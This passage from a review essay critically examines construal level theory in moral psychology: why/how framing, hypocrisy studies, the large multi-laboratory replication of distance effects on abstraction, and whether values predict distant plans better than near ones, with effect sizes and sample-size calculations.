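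In the weighting formula, asking "why" would lower w, the weight of the principle. With w at 0.5, the earlier wrong act, which scores −5 on principle and +1 on circumstances, gets a verdict of −2. If asking "why" lowers w to 0.3, the verdict becomes 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 1 = −0.8. With the same change, a good act that scores +5 on principle and −1 on motive drops from +2 to +0.8. A lower w could therefore explain why the Northwestern students gave both less blame and less praise.

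Eyal and colleagues tested the idea on 83 students at Ben-Gurion University. They dropped the health task and told one group to consider why the person in each story acted and another to consider how. A third group got no instruction. The students rated how wrong each act was, from −5 (very wrong) to 5 (completely ok). They also rated how much they had thought about the violated value and about the circumstances, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (a lot).

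| Story | Thought about circumstances: "how" | No instruction | "Why" | Rating of the act: "how" | No instruction | "Why" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 2.54 | 2.29 | 2.94 | −2.50 | −2.46 | −1.94 |
| Incest | 1.89 | 1.58 | 2.16 | −4.36 | −3.88 | −3.74 |
| Dog | 2.54 | 3.13 | 3.35 | −3.75 | −2.08 | −2.32 |
| All three | 2.32 | 2.33 | 2.82 | −3.54 | −2.81 | −2.67 |

The students who considered "why" reported thinking more about the circumstances than those who considered "how" (p = .011). They also judged the acts less harshly, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = .079). Eyal and colleagues also report that the "why" group thought less about the violated value, but they print the same test statistic for this result and the wrongness ratings, with different p values. At least one of these figures must be a misprint.

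Overall, the group without instructions thought about the circumstances as little as the "how" group did, yet judged the acts almost as mildly as the "why" group. If attention to circumstances makes people milder, this group should have judged as harshly as the "how" group. The results for individual stories fit this explanation better. For the flag, the group without instructions resembled the "how" group on both measures, and for the dog it was close to the "why" group on both. Only the incest story clearly does not fit. But with 24 to 31 people in each group, averages for single stories are too imprecise to show whether the explanation is right.

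In their rejoinder, Žeželj and Jokić applied the same instructions to good acts, in an online study of 107 Belgrade students. They expected a larger effect this time, because compromising details spoil a good impression more easily than mitigating details repair a bad one. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who considered why rated the acts 4.47 and those who considered how rated them 4.87. The difference was again only marginally significant (p = .089), and it was no larger in standard deviations than in the Israeli study. The "why" group reported slightly more thought about circumstances and slightly less about the moral value, but neither difference was statistically reliable.

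Žeželj and Jokić also point out that the question is ambiguous. Researchers ask "why" to draw attention to the goal of an action, but people reading a moral story may take it as a question about the cause. In the flag story, both answers are innocent. The woman's goal was a clean house, and the cause was a worn-out flag in her closet. Asking "why" could therefore make judgments milder even if it directed people to the goal, as researchers intend.

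### Excuses or vividness

Gong and Medin's preferred explanation is that asking "how" leads people to think concretely, which may make them picture an act more vividly and so react to it more strongly, whether with disgust or admiration. They cite Caruso and Gino, who found that people judge ethical matters more extremely with their eyes closed, apparently because they imagine the situation in more detail. They also cite a study of the Nuremberg trials, where prosecutors favoured very concrete descriptions of the defendants' acts.

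On this account, asking "how" can make the whole verdict more extreme without changing w. If it makes verdicts 50% stronger, −2 becomes −3 and +2 becomes +3. Average ratings of excusable wrongs and imperfect good acts cannot distinguish this from a change in w, because both explanations predict more blame and more praise after "how" than after "why".

Wrongs without an excuse could help distinguish the two explanations. A change in w has no effect when the circumstances support as harsh a judgment as the principle does, but vividness should still make the judgment harsher. The cheating story comes close, since the student's only excuse is that nobody seems worse off. In Studies 1 and 4, Gong and Medin found no sign that the effect differed between stories. This slightly favours vividness, but studies of 34 and 42 people could easily miss such a difference.

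The result for the flag story in Belgrade favours the explanation based on excuses. If "how" simply magnified people's reactions, students who found the act acceptable should have found it even more acceptable after "how", but they found it less acceptable. A change in w could produce this result if the students saw some disrespect in the act and gave it more weight after "how".

Comparisons with the groups that received no instructions also gave different results. In the Israeli test, the "how" group's overall ratings differed from those of the other groups, mostly because of the dog story, where thinking about how a family cooks a dog could well be repellent. In the rejoinder's test of good acts, the group without instructions averaged 5.06, so asking "how" did not increase praise, and it was the "why" group that differed. Both processes may occur, and their relative strength may depend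 on the story.

### Judging oneself and others

Abstract thinking may also have different effects depending on whose act people judge. Joris Lammers's *Abstraction increases hypocrisy* (2012) examined this possibility, but later papers contradict each other about its results (see the previous section). Jones (2011) described the experiments in detail while the paper was in press, when Diederik Stapel was listed as its second author.

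In the first experiment, 67 Dutch students read about someone who finds an abandoned bicycle and keeps it, although the law requires the finder to take it to the police. For some the finder was "you", and for others it was a person called Renee. The researchers told half of the students that the best way to make moral decisions is to focus on the big picture, and told the other half that it is to look at details and immediate consequences. Students given the abstract, big-picture instruction judged Renee more harshly than themselves, while those given the concrete instruction judged both about the same.

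Such instructions might lead students to give the answers they think the researchers want. So a second experiment, with another 200 students, changed only the date, describing cheating in an exam either now or a year from now. Students again judged others more harshly than themselves only when the cheating was a year away.

A gap between how people judge themselves and how they judge Renee does not show which judgment changed. Abstract thinking could have made people harsher on Renee, milder on themselves, or both. It could also have made them milder on Renee, as Gong and Medin wrote in 2012, if it made them even milder on themselves.

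In a further experiment that helps settle this, students wrote about their present life or their life in 10 to 15 years, then judged the bicycle story and rated their agreement with moral arguments. Jones reports that after writing about the present, they tended to judge both themselves and Renee by consequences, for example that nobody was using the bicycle. After writing about the future, they still judged themselves by consequences but held Renee to rules. This fits Gong and Medin's 2014 summary that distance made people harsher on others and milder on themselves.

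Lammers and Stapel attributed the double standard to abstraction, which leaves people more room to describe what they did in a flattering way than concrete details do. The weighting formula doesn't account for this because it treats the principle as fixed, whereas someone who describes the act as "putting an unused bicycle to use" has replaced the principle.

Morinaga, Abe and colleagues (2018), in *道徳的偽善に関する研究* ("Research on moral hypocrisy"), did not find the same hypocrisy in Japan. A 2022 paper with the same title, by 阿部, 清末 and colleagues, describes the experiment. In it, 93 students answered questions about their present or future lives, then judged a story in which they or someone else, late for an exam, used a bicycle that another person had left standing. The difference between how students judged themselves and how they judged others did not depend on which questions they had answered.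 Morinaga and colleagues report that students in the abstract condition judged the act more mildly whoever had done it. The researchers suspected that taking a bicycle in public had made students worry about being seen, but a second experiment, with 72 students, found no effect of whether anyone else was present.

### Whether the theory still predicts a direction

If harsher judgments after "why" show that people relied on principle, and milder ones show that they looked for excuses, no result of the task can count against the theory. Eyal and colleagues draw the modest lesson that researchers must check in each study what a manipulation does, even a well-established one. But they proposed that "why" works in reverse for moral stories to explain data they already had from two laboratories, and the original theory gave no reason to expect this reversal.

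The retellings in Study 2 are also a problem for Eyal and colleagues' suggestion that "why" may not produce a higher level of construal in this context. The students who had answered "why" retold the stories in more abstract language. If that language reflects their construal level, they thought more abstractly and still judged more mildly, so abstract thinking did not lead them to judge by principle. Defenders can reply that abstract language is a poor measure of construal level, but they would then need another measure that is separate from how harshly people judge the act.

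A search for reasons also does not explain milder judgments after tasks that don't involve asking "why". Naming the category that dogs belong to gives no practice in finding excuses, so the original prediction of harsher judgments should apply. Gong and Medin found milder judgments, and there was almost no difference in the Hebrew repeat. The Japanese students also judged more mildly after thinking about their future, which did not require them to explain anyone's behaviour. Each of these results is weak on its own, but none shows the harsher judgments that the theory predicts.

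A version of the proposal could still be tested. Researchers could first ask a separate group why each person in a set of stories acted, then sort the stories by whether the answers excuse the act or make it look worse. If asking "why" works by bringing explanations to mind, it should soften judgments of the siblings who loved each other and harden judgments of a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother for money. If it softened judgments of him too, a search for excuses could not be the reason.

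## The 78-laboratory test of whether distance makes thinking abstract

Hardly any of the researchers who studied distant taboo acts checked whether a later date made participants think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance has this effect, without using moral stories, on 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Participants described actions set next year slightly more abstractly than actions set tomorrow, with an average difference of about a third of one answer on a 19-item questionnaire. Distance in space and low likelihood made no detectable difference. Distance between people seemed to make descriptions more concrete, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but that result disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how flattering the descriptions were.

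### A strong record built on small studies

Until recently, the direct effect of distance on abstraction looked well supported. The most comprehensive meta-analysis, by Soderberg and colleagues (2015), pooled the results of many studies. According to Calderon and colleagues, it found medium-sized effects of distance on both abstraction and the judgments and choices that are supposed to follow from it. After Soderberg and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the 95% interval around their estimate was still above zero, starting at g = 0.23.

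But most of the experiments were small. The median experiment on the direct effect had 70 participants, and in *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*, Ask, Mac Giolla and colleagues give an even smaller median of 48 for the theory's wider literature. With 70 people in two groups, an observed difference has to reach a d of about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If journals print mostly significant results, the published average will look medium-sized whether the true effect is 0.4 or 0.04.

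Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Soderberg's data in a preprint that Calderon and colleagues describe. They combined several models of publication bias, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better. The corrected direct effect was close to zero. They also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of this size should produce.

The two teams used the same data, but one correction left an effect of at least 0.23 and the other left almost none. Every such correction depends on assumptions about studies that nobody has seen, so researchers needed new data to settle the question.

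Some of the first new data went against the theory. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two experiments in which people had construed unlikely events more abstractly than likely ones. Neither repeat found the effect, although they had 115 and 120 participants and the originals had 20 and 34. Before the larger project collected any data, the Replication Index blog post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) predicted that the project might find a statistically significant effect because of its large sample, but that the effect would be below d = 0.2.

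### Which experiments the project repeated

Calderon and colleagues looked for experiments that varied a single kind of distance and measured construal level directly. They began with 134 experiments from Soderberg's meta-analysis and excluded 47 that they judged to measure something else, such as whether people cared more about an outcome's desirability than its feasibility. They also searched a list of 844 papers on the theory. Although the theory's other predictions depend on the direct effect of distance on construal level, only six papers outside the meta-analysis contained an experiment on it.

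The researchers then tested five measures by directly asking people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms and checking whether each measure detected the difference. Only the Behavior Identification Form (BIF) worked as intended, with a very large effect (d = 1.42). The other four may work better on paper, the format they were designed for, but some of the earlier evidence relied on them.

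The remaining choices favoured the theory, if anything. Calderon and colleagues excluded experiments that others had already failed to replicate or whose original results did not fully support the theory. To test distance in time, they chose Liberman and Trope's first study from 1998, one of the most cited in the field. For distance in space, only the first study in a 2006 paper by Fujita and colleagues met all their criteria. No experiment on social distance or likelihood met the criteria, so the team adapted the time and space designs for those.

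The project was a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before data collection and the journal commits to publishing the results whatever they show. The journal received the plan in October 2020. The project asked each laboratory for at least 100 participants, and data collection ran from July 2023 to October 2024. The participants' average age was 21.6, and 69% were women.

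### Four ways to make an action distant

A computer randomly assigned each participant to one of four experiments and to its near or far version. In all four, the outcome was the number of abstract descriptions each participant chose on the BIF.

In the experiment on time, participants imagined 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, with prompts such as "Think about yourself painting a room next year". Liberman and Trope had given 32 people the same task, but first had them describe seven other activities in their own words. The new study left out this writing task, partly on reviewers' advice. The writing may have given the original participants longer to imagine the near or distant future.

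In the spatial distance test, participants imagined that they had moved to a new apartment and were doing 13 activities there. In the original study, 68 students in New York imagined the apartment either just outside their own city or just outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. In the new version, each laboratory used its own city and a distant one in the same country. Students in Gothenburg, for example, imagined living near Gothenburg or near Kiruna, more than 1,200 km to the north. Fujita's published article describes a different scenario, in which participants help a friend move. Calderon and colleagues followed the materials they received from the original researchers, who confirmed having used them.

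In the social distance experiment, participants were asked to imagine someone else doing all 25 activities on the form. The survey software used each participant's own details to generate a description of this person. In the close version, a British woman of 24 might read about Hannah, who is 26, has a similar education and shares several of her interests. In the distant version, she would read about Paul, who is 44, has a very different education and shares none of her interests.

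In the experiment on likelihood, participants imagined that they had agreed to help a friend move if the friend got a new job. The friend thought the chance of getting it was 95% or 5%. Participants then imagined nine activities that a separate group had rated as relevant to moving.

### The results

| Kind of distance | People | Original d | New d (95% interval) | Abstract choices, near | Abstract choices, far | People needed to detect the new effect |
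|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,941 | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 4,927 |
| Space | 2,973 | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 18,682 |
| Social relation | 2,926 | No direct original | −0.27 (−0.35 to −0.19) | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | 439 |
| Likelihood | 2,936 | No direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | 31,787 |

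Positive values of d support the theory. The last column gives the total number of people needed, across two groups, for an 80% chance of a significant result.

Only time had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, and it was about 9% as large as the original effect. If someone picked one participant at random from each group, the one who imagined next year would have the higher score about 52 times in 100, compared with about 74 times in 100 under the original effect. The original estimate was very imprecise, with an interval from 0.18 to 1.66, but even its lower end is above the top of the new interval.

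An effect this small is hard to detect. Even with 2,941 people, the project had only a somewhat better than even chance of finding it. A typical earlier experiment would have produced a significant result in the predicted direction about 5% of the time, compared with 2.5% if there were no effect. Many of the earlier significant results must therefore come from luck, selective publication or flexible analysis, unless the earlier methods produced much larger effects.

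The effect of time also varied across the 19 activities, which the average does not show. When participants imagined next year, they chose the abstract description reliably more often for five activities and reliably less often for another five. If time had no effect on any activity, about one of the 19 should have shown a reliable difference by chance. The date therefore seems to make people describe some actions more abstractly and others less. A general shift towards abstract thinking should have made abstract descriptions more common for most of the 19.

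Results varied between laboratories no more than chance would produce, and the researchers found no sign that country, language or taking part online made a difference. This counts against the idea that the direct effect is large in some cultures and missing in others. Small differences are still possible, because each laboratory supplied fewer than 40 people per experiment on average. For distance in time, Calderon and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new laboratory would probably lie between −0.13 and 0.29.

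### Why similar people seemed to get more abstract descriptions

Participants described the similar person's actions more abstractly than the dissimilar person's, which contradicts the theory. The likely reason is a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions give the purpose of an action, and these tend to sound better than the concrete descriptions of how the action is done. For example, "getting organized" is more flattering than "writing things down".

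Before the project began, a reviewer warned that the abstract descriptions might sound more positive and that people might choose kinder descriptions for someone close to them. Calderon and colleagues had about 300 people compare the two descriptions of each action, and they did rate the abstract ones as more positive (d = 0.75). The researchers then checked an earlier experiment on social distance with a similar design. Controlling for pleasantness did not change its result, so they expected pleasantness to have little effect on their own.

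Their data showed otherwise. A participant who feels some warmth towards Hannah may prefer to say she is getting organized, and may not care how Paul comes across. Each flattering choice raises Hannah's abstraction score, even if the participant pictures both people in the same detail.

To separate the two influences, Calderon and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the individual answers. It lets the effect of distance depend on the gap, which is how much more pleasant the abstract description of an action is than the concrete one. The effects are in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the abstract description:

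effect of social distance = 0.01 − 0.34 × gap

effect of time = 0.22 − 0.15 × gap

At a gap of 0.75, social distance has an effect of about −0.25, so the odds of an abstract choice are about 22% lower for the dissimilar person. When the gap is zero, the effect nearly disappears. The standardised effect goes from −0.27 to 0.006, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. Correcting for the gap therefore removes the evidence against the theory, but it doesn't provide evidence for the theory.

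The same correction raises the effect of time from 0.08 to 0.12 (interval 0.06 to 0.19). Time increased abstract choices most where the two descriptions were about equally pleasant, and the estimated effect falls to zero where they differ in pleasantness by about 1.5, the largest gap on the form. This is a little surprising, because Trope and Liberman hold that distance in time makes people more positive, which should have drawn participants towards the pleasant descriptions for actions set next year. The corrected figure applies to an action whose two descriptions are equally pleasant, and most actions on the form have a gap. The estimates for space and likelihood stayed very small after similar corrections, at 0.03 each.

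This flaw also affects moral research that uses the BIF to show why distance changes a verdict. Someone who thinks well of a person will describe that person's actions kindly and judge them leniently. The BIF counts the kind descriptions as abstract thinking, so abstraction will seem linked to leniency even if it does not cause it. In the first Israeli study, the abstract descriptions were accusations, which would make abstraction seem linked to harshness instead.

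### What the critics object to

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, argues that the project fell short of established research standards. It cites inattentive participants, people who answered in a non-native language, and translations that changed the meaning of the materials. It also calls the manipulations of distance confusing, weak or confounded with pleasantness, and says that the manipulation checks did not test the manipulations actually used. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply as of early October 2026, but their report gives enough information to assess most of these points.

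Many participants were inattentive. Given six options, 17.4% across the project and 21.5% in the experiment on time could not pick out what they had been asked to imagine. With these people excluded, the estimate for time is still 0.08, but its interval now runs from −0.004 to 0.17, which just includes zero.

If inattentive participants show no effect and everyone else shows the original effect of 0.92, about 91% of participants would have to be inattentive to bring the average down to 0.08. With 21.5% inattentive, an average of 0.08 implies an effect of only about 0.10 among the rest.

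The critics could answer that one multiple-choice question is a lenient test of attention. A participant can remember the words "next year" and still ignore them while choosing how to describe brushing teeth. The pace of the survey gives this some support, since participants in the experiment on time answered about 65 questions in a median of 7.9 minutes. That is roughly seven seconds each, which leaves little time to picture anything. Real inattention was probably higher than 21.5%, but it would have to be several times higher to explain the gap between the new and old results.

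The objections about language are harder to check because the survey asked for nationality but not native language. Each translation went through independent back-translation, which catches plain errors better than shifts in tone. The best available evidence is that language made no detectable difference to the results. About 4,400 participants, more than a third of the total, came from laboratories in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand. If translation had destroyed a substantial effect elsewhere, the effect should still have appeared in those countries.

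All four manipulations strongly changed how distant things seemed to participants. The difference was smallest for time, comparing tomorrow with next year (d = 0.98), and largest for likelihood (d = 1.98). Yet likelihood had almost no effect on abstraction, and time was the only manipulation with an effect in the predicted direction. Laboratories where participants felt the distance more strongly did not find larger effects on abstraction.

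The critics are right that these checks cannot show that participants had any sense of distance while they filled in the form. Calderon and colleagues had each participant rate a manipulation from an experiment they had not taken part in, so that the ratings would not depend on memory or on earlier answers. The ratings therefore show only that next year feels distant when a researcher asks about it.

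For time and space, however, this objection also applies to the original studies. Liberman and Trope used nearly the same words and reported a very large effect with 32 people. If "next year" is too weak to change how people think, their result needs another explanation. The objection is stronger for social distance and likelihood, where the designs were new and varied more than distance. Paul is less likeable than Hannah as well as less familiar, and a friend with a 5% chance of getting a job will probably be disappointed.

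Another limitation, which Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, is that they used only one measure. The BIF covers the difference between why and how, but the theory also describes abstract thinking as using broad categories and attending to causes. Direct instructions strongly affected scores on the form, which shows that it can detect abstract thinking when people are trying to do it, but it may be less sensitive to a change that people do not notice in themselves. Calderon and colleagues mention a revised version that may show larger and more reliable effects of time.

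### How large the effect of time might be

The critics also reanalysed some of the project's data and ran a new study, and they report an effect of temporal distance in both. Calderon and colleagues found one too, so the disagreement is about how large the effect is and how widely it holds.

The best independent support for the theory comes from a large preregistered experiment by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021), which found that time had an effect of d = 0.28. That is well above the project's average of 0.08, but just inside the range that Calderon and colleagues expect for a new laboratory. On their 19-item form, an effect of this size would amount to about one extra abstract answer. A researcher would need around 400 people to detect it reliably, far more than most of the earlier studies had.

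These studies suggest that a later date makes people describe everyday actions a little more abstractly. The effect is probably between 0.05 and 0.3, and the project's estimate should count for more because the project was large and covered many places. There is no comparable evidence of an effect for space, likelihood or social distance.

Research beyond the direct effect has held up no better. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* repeated 20 randomly chosen studies with samples 2.5 times the original size, and 19 failed to replicate. The average effect was below r = 0.10 (d of about 0.2). The replications averaged 326 people each, enough to reliably detect effects of about d = 0.3 or more, so small effects could still exist in some of the 19. The audit's abstract does not list the studies, so it is unclear from the abstract how many concerned moral judgment.

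The audit complements the 78-laboratory project. Calderon and colleagues measured one step very precisely, but with only one questionnaire, so a defender of the theory can say they chose the wrong measure. That objection is harder to make against the audit, because its 20 studies were chosen at random and so presumably used the methods that researchers on the theory normally use.

Another commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, recommends that researchers consider how theories should change as evidence accumulates, instead of treating such results as a theory's success or failure. It also recommends making theories findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, as many scientists already try to do with data. These changes would help if they led supporters of construal level theory to state in advance which actions, distances and measures should show the effect,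 and how large it should be. The theory currently treats the link between distance and abstraction as a basic feature of human thought, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that was barely detectable among nearly 3,000 people.

### What follows for moral judgment

Calderon and colleagues' results weaken the theory's explanation of how distance would change moral judgment. They cannot show that distance leaves moral judgment unchanged, because the researchers did not ask anyone to make a moral judgment.

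If distance affects moral judgments only by making people think more abstractly, its effect on judgments equals its effect on abstraction multiplied by the effect of abstraction on judgments. Suppose the second effect is strong, so that judgments become half a standard deviation harsher when abstraction rises by one standard deviation. An effect of 0.08 on abstraction would then make judgments 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 standard deviations harsher, and researchers would need nearly 20,000 people to detect that reliably. With the corrected estimate of 0.12, judgments would be 0.06 standard deviations harsher, and researchers would still need almost 9,000 people.

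The Israeli study of taboo acts a year away had only 58 participants, so a difference had to exceed half a standard deviation to be significant. Such a small change in abstraction is very unlikely to have produced an effect of that size. Either the study overstated the effect, or the date influenced moral judgment in some other way, for example by making participants less emotional about the act.

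Defenders of the theory could reply that the way people describe brushing their teeth is a poor guide to how they describe incest. People may describe routine actions in much the same way whatever the date, but see a taboo act as a violation of principle only when it is far off. The first Israeli study came close to testing this. A large replication could test it properly if it offered abstract descriptions that did not condemn the act.

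The project also helps explain why the Belgrade study found no effect of time. The new ratings suggest that next year usually does feel distant, at least when people think about it. But the distance hardly makes their thinking more abstract, so there was little reason to expect the students' moral judgments to change. The Belgrade result is therefore weak evidence on whether abstract thinking makes people judge more strictly.

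Social distance is a different case, because *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* found that people judged wrongs more harshly from someone else's viewpoint. Abstract thinking now looks less likely to explain that effect, since participants in the 78-laboratory project described a dissimilar person's actions no more abstractly than a similar person's once pleasantness was accounted for. The comparison is imperfect because the Belgrade participants answered on behalf of someone they knew, while those in the project imagined a stranger acting. Still, it gives more weight to the simpler explanation that people expect others to be stricter than themselves.

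The project is not evidence for or against the finding that asking "why" made judgments milder, because the why/how task does not involve distance. It does mean that if a later date or a more remote place changes a moral judgment, researchers can no longer assume that abstract thinking is the reason. They would need to measure how abstractly the same participants are thinking, using descriptions that are neither flattering nor accusatory.

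## Whether values guide plans for next year better than plans for tomorrow

A person who values helping others may agree to volunteer next year but find reasons not to volunteer tomorrow. Construal level theory explains this by saying that values are abstract, so they should shape distant plans, while practical details should matter more as the date approaches. Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues (2009), in *When values matter*, found that people's values matched their intentions better for the distant future than for the near future. But experiments of this kind compare correlations, which are imprecise in small samples. Values might also predict distant plans better because people don't yet have to give anything up for them.

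### Four experiments on values and intentions

Eyal and colleagues measured values with an inventory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Participants rate how far each of 56 items is a guiding principle in their lives. Researchers then average related items into scores for ten broad values. For example, "forgiving", "helpful" and "loyal" count towards benevolence, while "ambitious", "influential" and "successful" count towards achievement (Ledgerwood, Trope and Liberman, 2010, *Flexibility and Consistency in Evaluative Responding*).

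*Manipulating the odds*, a later study of cheating, reports that participants in the first experiment read eleven hypothetical situations, each with an action that expressed one of the values. In the second, they rated how likely they were to do 30 things, such as using environmentally friendly products, either next week or next year. In both experiments, values predicted intentions for the distant future better than intentions for the near future.

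Ledgerwood and colleagues report that in the second experiment, the average correlation between a value and the matching intentions was 0.40 for next year and 0.25 for next week. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences between people's plans that their values account for, which is only 16% for next year and about 6% for next week.

In the third experiment, participants said how much time they would give to help a graduate student with her dissertation experiments, which took place either in the early morning, an inconvenient time, or in the afternoon. How much they valued benevolence predicted their answers better when the work was far off. The time of day mattered more when the work was soon, much as the clock did in the radio experiment.

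In the fourth experiment, Eyal and colleagues also varied how participants construed the behaviour. Values and intentions matched more closely for distant plans and high-level construals than for near plans and low-level ones. Varying construal tests the proposed mechanism more directly, but a high-level description can make the match trivial. If a researcher calls giving blood "helping others", a participant who has just rated "helpful" as a guiding principle is almost answering the same question again.

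### Abstract thinking without a change of date

Torelli and Kaikati (2009) manipulated people's mindset instead of the date. They concluded that people judge and act in line with their values when they think abstractly about their actions, but not when they think concretely. Among other things, they asked participants how willing they were to go out of their way to recycle a mobile phone battery. According to the Overcoming Bias blog post *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, a group that did neither mindset task gave the same results as the concrete group. That suggests people normally think concretely about what they will do.

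If values guide distant plans better than near ones, that would help explain why values often failed to predict behaviour in earlier studies. Torelli and Kaikati cite Darley and Batson (1973), who found no correlation between values and helping among theology students on their way to give a talk.

Ledgerwood and colleagues compared how much people's general beliefs and a stranger's opinion influence their votes. At the start of a semester, students rated statements about whether American society works as it should. Several weeks later, they did an abstract or a concrete task, learned whether their supposed discussion partner favoured universal healthcare, and said how they would vote on it. According to construal level theory, students' support for the status quo should influence their vote more after the abstract task, and the partner's opinion should do so more after the concrete one.

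| Task | Weight of support for the status quo | Weight of the partner's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −0.31 (standard error 0.27) | 2.63 (0.75) |
| Abstract | −0.58 (0.23) | −0.27 (0.62) |
| Change, calculated from the rows above | −0.27 (0.35) | −2.90 (0.97) |

Ideology had a statistically significant weight only after the abstract task, and the partner's opinion only after the concrete task. Ledgerwood and colleagues take this as support for both predictions. But the weight of the partner's opinion differed between tasks by about three standard errors, and the weight of ideology by less than one. If the task had no effect on ideology's weight, a difference at least that large would occur about 45% of the time. The data therefore support the claim that abstract thinking makes people less influenced by a stranger's opinion, but give little support to the claim that it makes them rely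 more on their principles.

### How many people the comparison needs

Two correlations can look different without differing significantly. With 40 people in each group, for example, a correlation of 0.5 is statistically significant and a correlation of 0.2 is not, but the difference between them is not significant (p = .14).

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.5 and 0.2, a researcher needs about 134 people in each group. The calculation first converts each correlation r to a scale on which its sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of people:

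z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

This gives 0.549 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.203 for a correlation of 0.2, a difference of 0.346. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2 / (n − 3)). An 80% chance of a significant result requires a true difference of 2.80 standard errors, so:

n = 3 + 2 × (2.80 / 0.346)² ≈ 134

By contrast, a single group of about 29 people is enough to show that a correlation of 0.5 is above zero.

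The median study of construal level theory has 48 participants. With those participants split into two groups, a researcher would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference between correlations of 0.5 and 0.2. If the correlation for the near future were 0.2, the one for the distant future would have to reach about 0.67 to be significantly higher. The healthcare study had about 35 students in each group, judging by its standard errors. Its standardised weights for ideology were −0.42 and −0.16, and it would have needed about 195 students in each group to tell them apart.

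The difference that Eyal and colleagues found, 0.40 against 0.25, is harder to detect. Detecting it for a single value would take about 560 people in each group. An average over ten values is more precise, and about 60 people in each group would be enough if each value were independent evidence. But the same people answered all the questions, so the number needed is probably between 60 and 560. Publication bias could also have exaggerated the difference. As of early October 2026, no large direct replication of these experiments, or of Torelli and Kaikati's, appears to have been published.

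People may also expect their values to change. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* compares how well people's present values and the values they expected to hold later predicted their intentions for the future. Expected values predicted intentions related to openness (a standardised weight of 0.38), while present values predicted those related to conservation, which covers tradition and security (0.52). For values about the welfare of others, neither made a reliable separate contribution (0.17 each). If people plan for the person they expect to become, their present values are the wrong standard for judging some of their distant plans.

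### Selfish and altruistic choices

In *Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events* (2009), Agerström and Björklund ran five experiments on situations in which selfish motives conflict with concern for others. People who thought about the distant future said they would be more likely to choose the altruistic option, and were more likely to commit to it. They also expected to feel guiltier about acting selfishly and considered selfishness more immoral.

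Differences between averages like these are easier to detect than differences between correlations. But the averages could differ because everyone becomes more generous about next year, whatever their values. Agerström and Björklund therefore tested whether the effect of time depended on how strongly people held moral values, and report that it did. This is their most direct evidence for the claim about values, but the test also requires the largest sample.

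They drew on a distinction by Kivetz and Tyler (2007), which Mårtensson summarises in *Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments*. Values and principles motivate a person's "idealistic self", while practical concerns motivate the "pragmatic self". Distance is supposed to bring out the idealistic self, so people should hold themselves to a higher standard when planning for next year than for tomorrow. That conflicts with the research on hypocrisy, in which distance seemed to make people more lenient towards themselves.

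### Plans that cost nothing yet

Values could predict plans for next year better than plans for tomorrow just because fewer practical concerns affect the distant plan, even if the person thinks about both equally abstractly. Someone deciding whether to help at eight tomorrow morning may consider the sleep they would lose tonight and an exam they have at nine. If the morning is a year away, they would lose no sleep now and don't yet know their schedule for that day.

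A simple model shows that this could produce the correlations Eyal and colleagues found:

intention = value − k × cost

Here k is the share of an action's cost that people feel when they decide. Suppose that costs are unrelated to values and vary 3.87 times as much from person to person as values do. If people feel the full cost of an action next week (k = 1), the correlation between value and intention is 1 / √(1 + 3.87²), or 0.25. If they feel only 59% of the cost of an action next year (k = 0.59), the correlation rises to 1 / √(1 + (0.59 × 3.87)²), or 0.40, even though the value has the same weight in both cases.

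The explanation based on drawbacks also fits the volunteering experiment, since an early start is less off-putting when it is a year away. Mårtensson describes a finding by Choi and colleagues that Americans and Koreans were both more willing to donate blood when the donation was further in the future. This fits too, because the needle and the lost afternoon were also further away.

However, time discounting, the tendency to give later costs and benefits less weight, is not a full explanation. If it shrank the benefit of helping as much as the cost, values would guide plans for next year no better than plans for tomorrow. The explanation works if some of the reward comes before the cost, and it often does, because a person who promises to help can look and feel generous immediately. *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals* similarly suggests that people use abstract thinking more for the image they present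 to others and concrete thinking more for decisions with personal consequences.

The two explanations are hard to separate because many costs count as low-level features in construal level theory. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* applies the theory to political attitudes and predicts that material self-interest, because it is concrete, carries more weight in judgments about the near future. The same prediction follows if distant costs simply feel smaller.

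Some existing results support the construal level explanation. Torelli and Kaikati changed people's mindset without changing the date, so the delay of a sacrifice cannot explain their findings, though an abstract task might simply remind people of their values. Agerström and Björklund's participants rated selfish behaviour as more immoral when it was further in the future, and giving a rating requires no sacrifice at either date. However, people might go easier on selfish behaviour that they expect to engage in soon.

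A better test would make the cost immediate whatever the date of the action. Participants could decide how much of their own money to give today, with no refund, for a charity event either tomorrow or next year. If their values still predicted donations better for next year's event than for tomorrow's, deferred costs could not be the reason. If that difference disappeared when people paid today but returned when they could pay on the day of the event, the cost explanation would be much more convincing. Researchers would also have to measure how abstractly participants think about the event, since a later date alone hardly makes their thinking more abstract.

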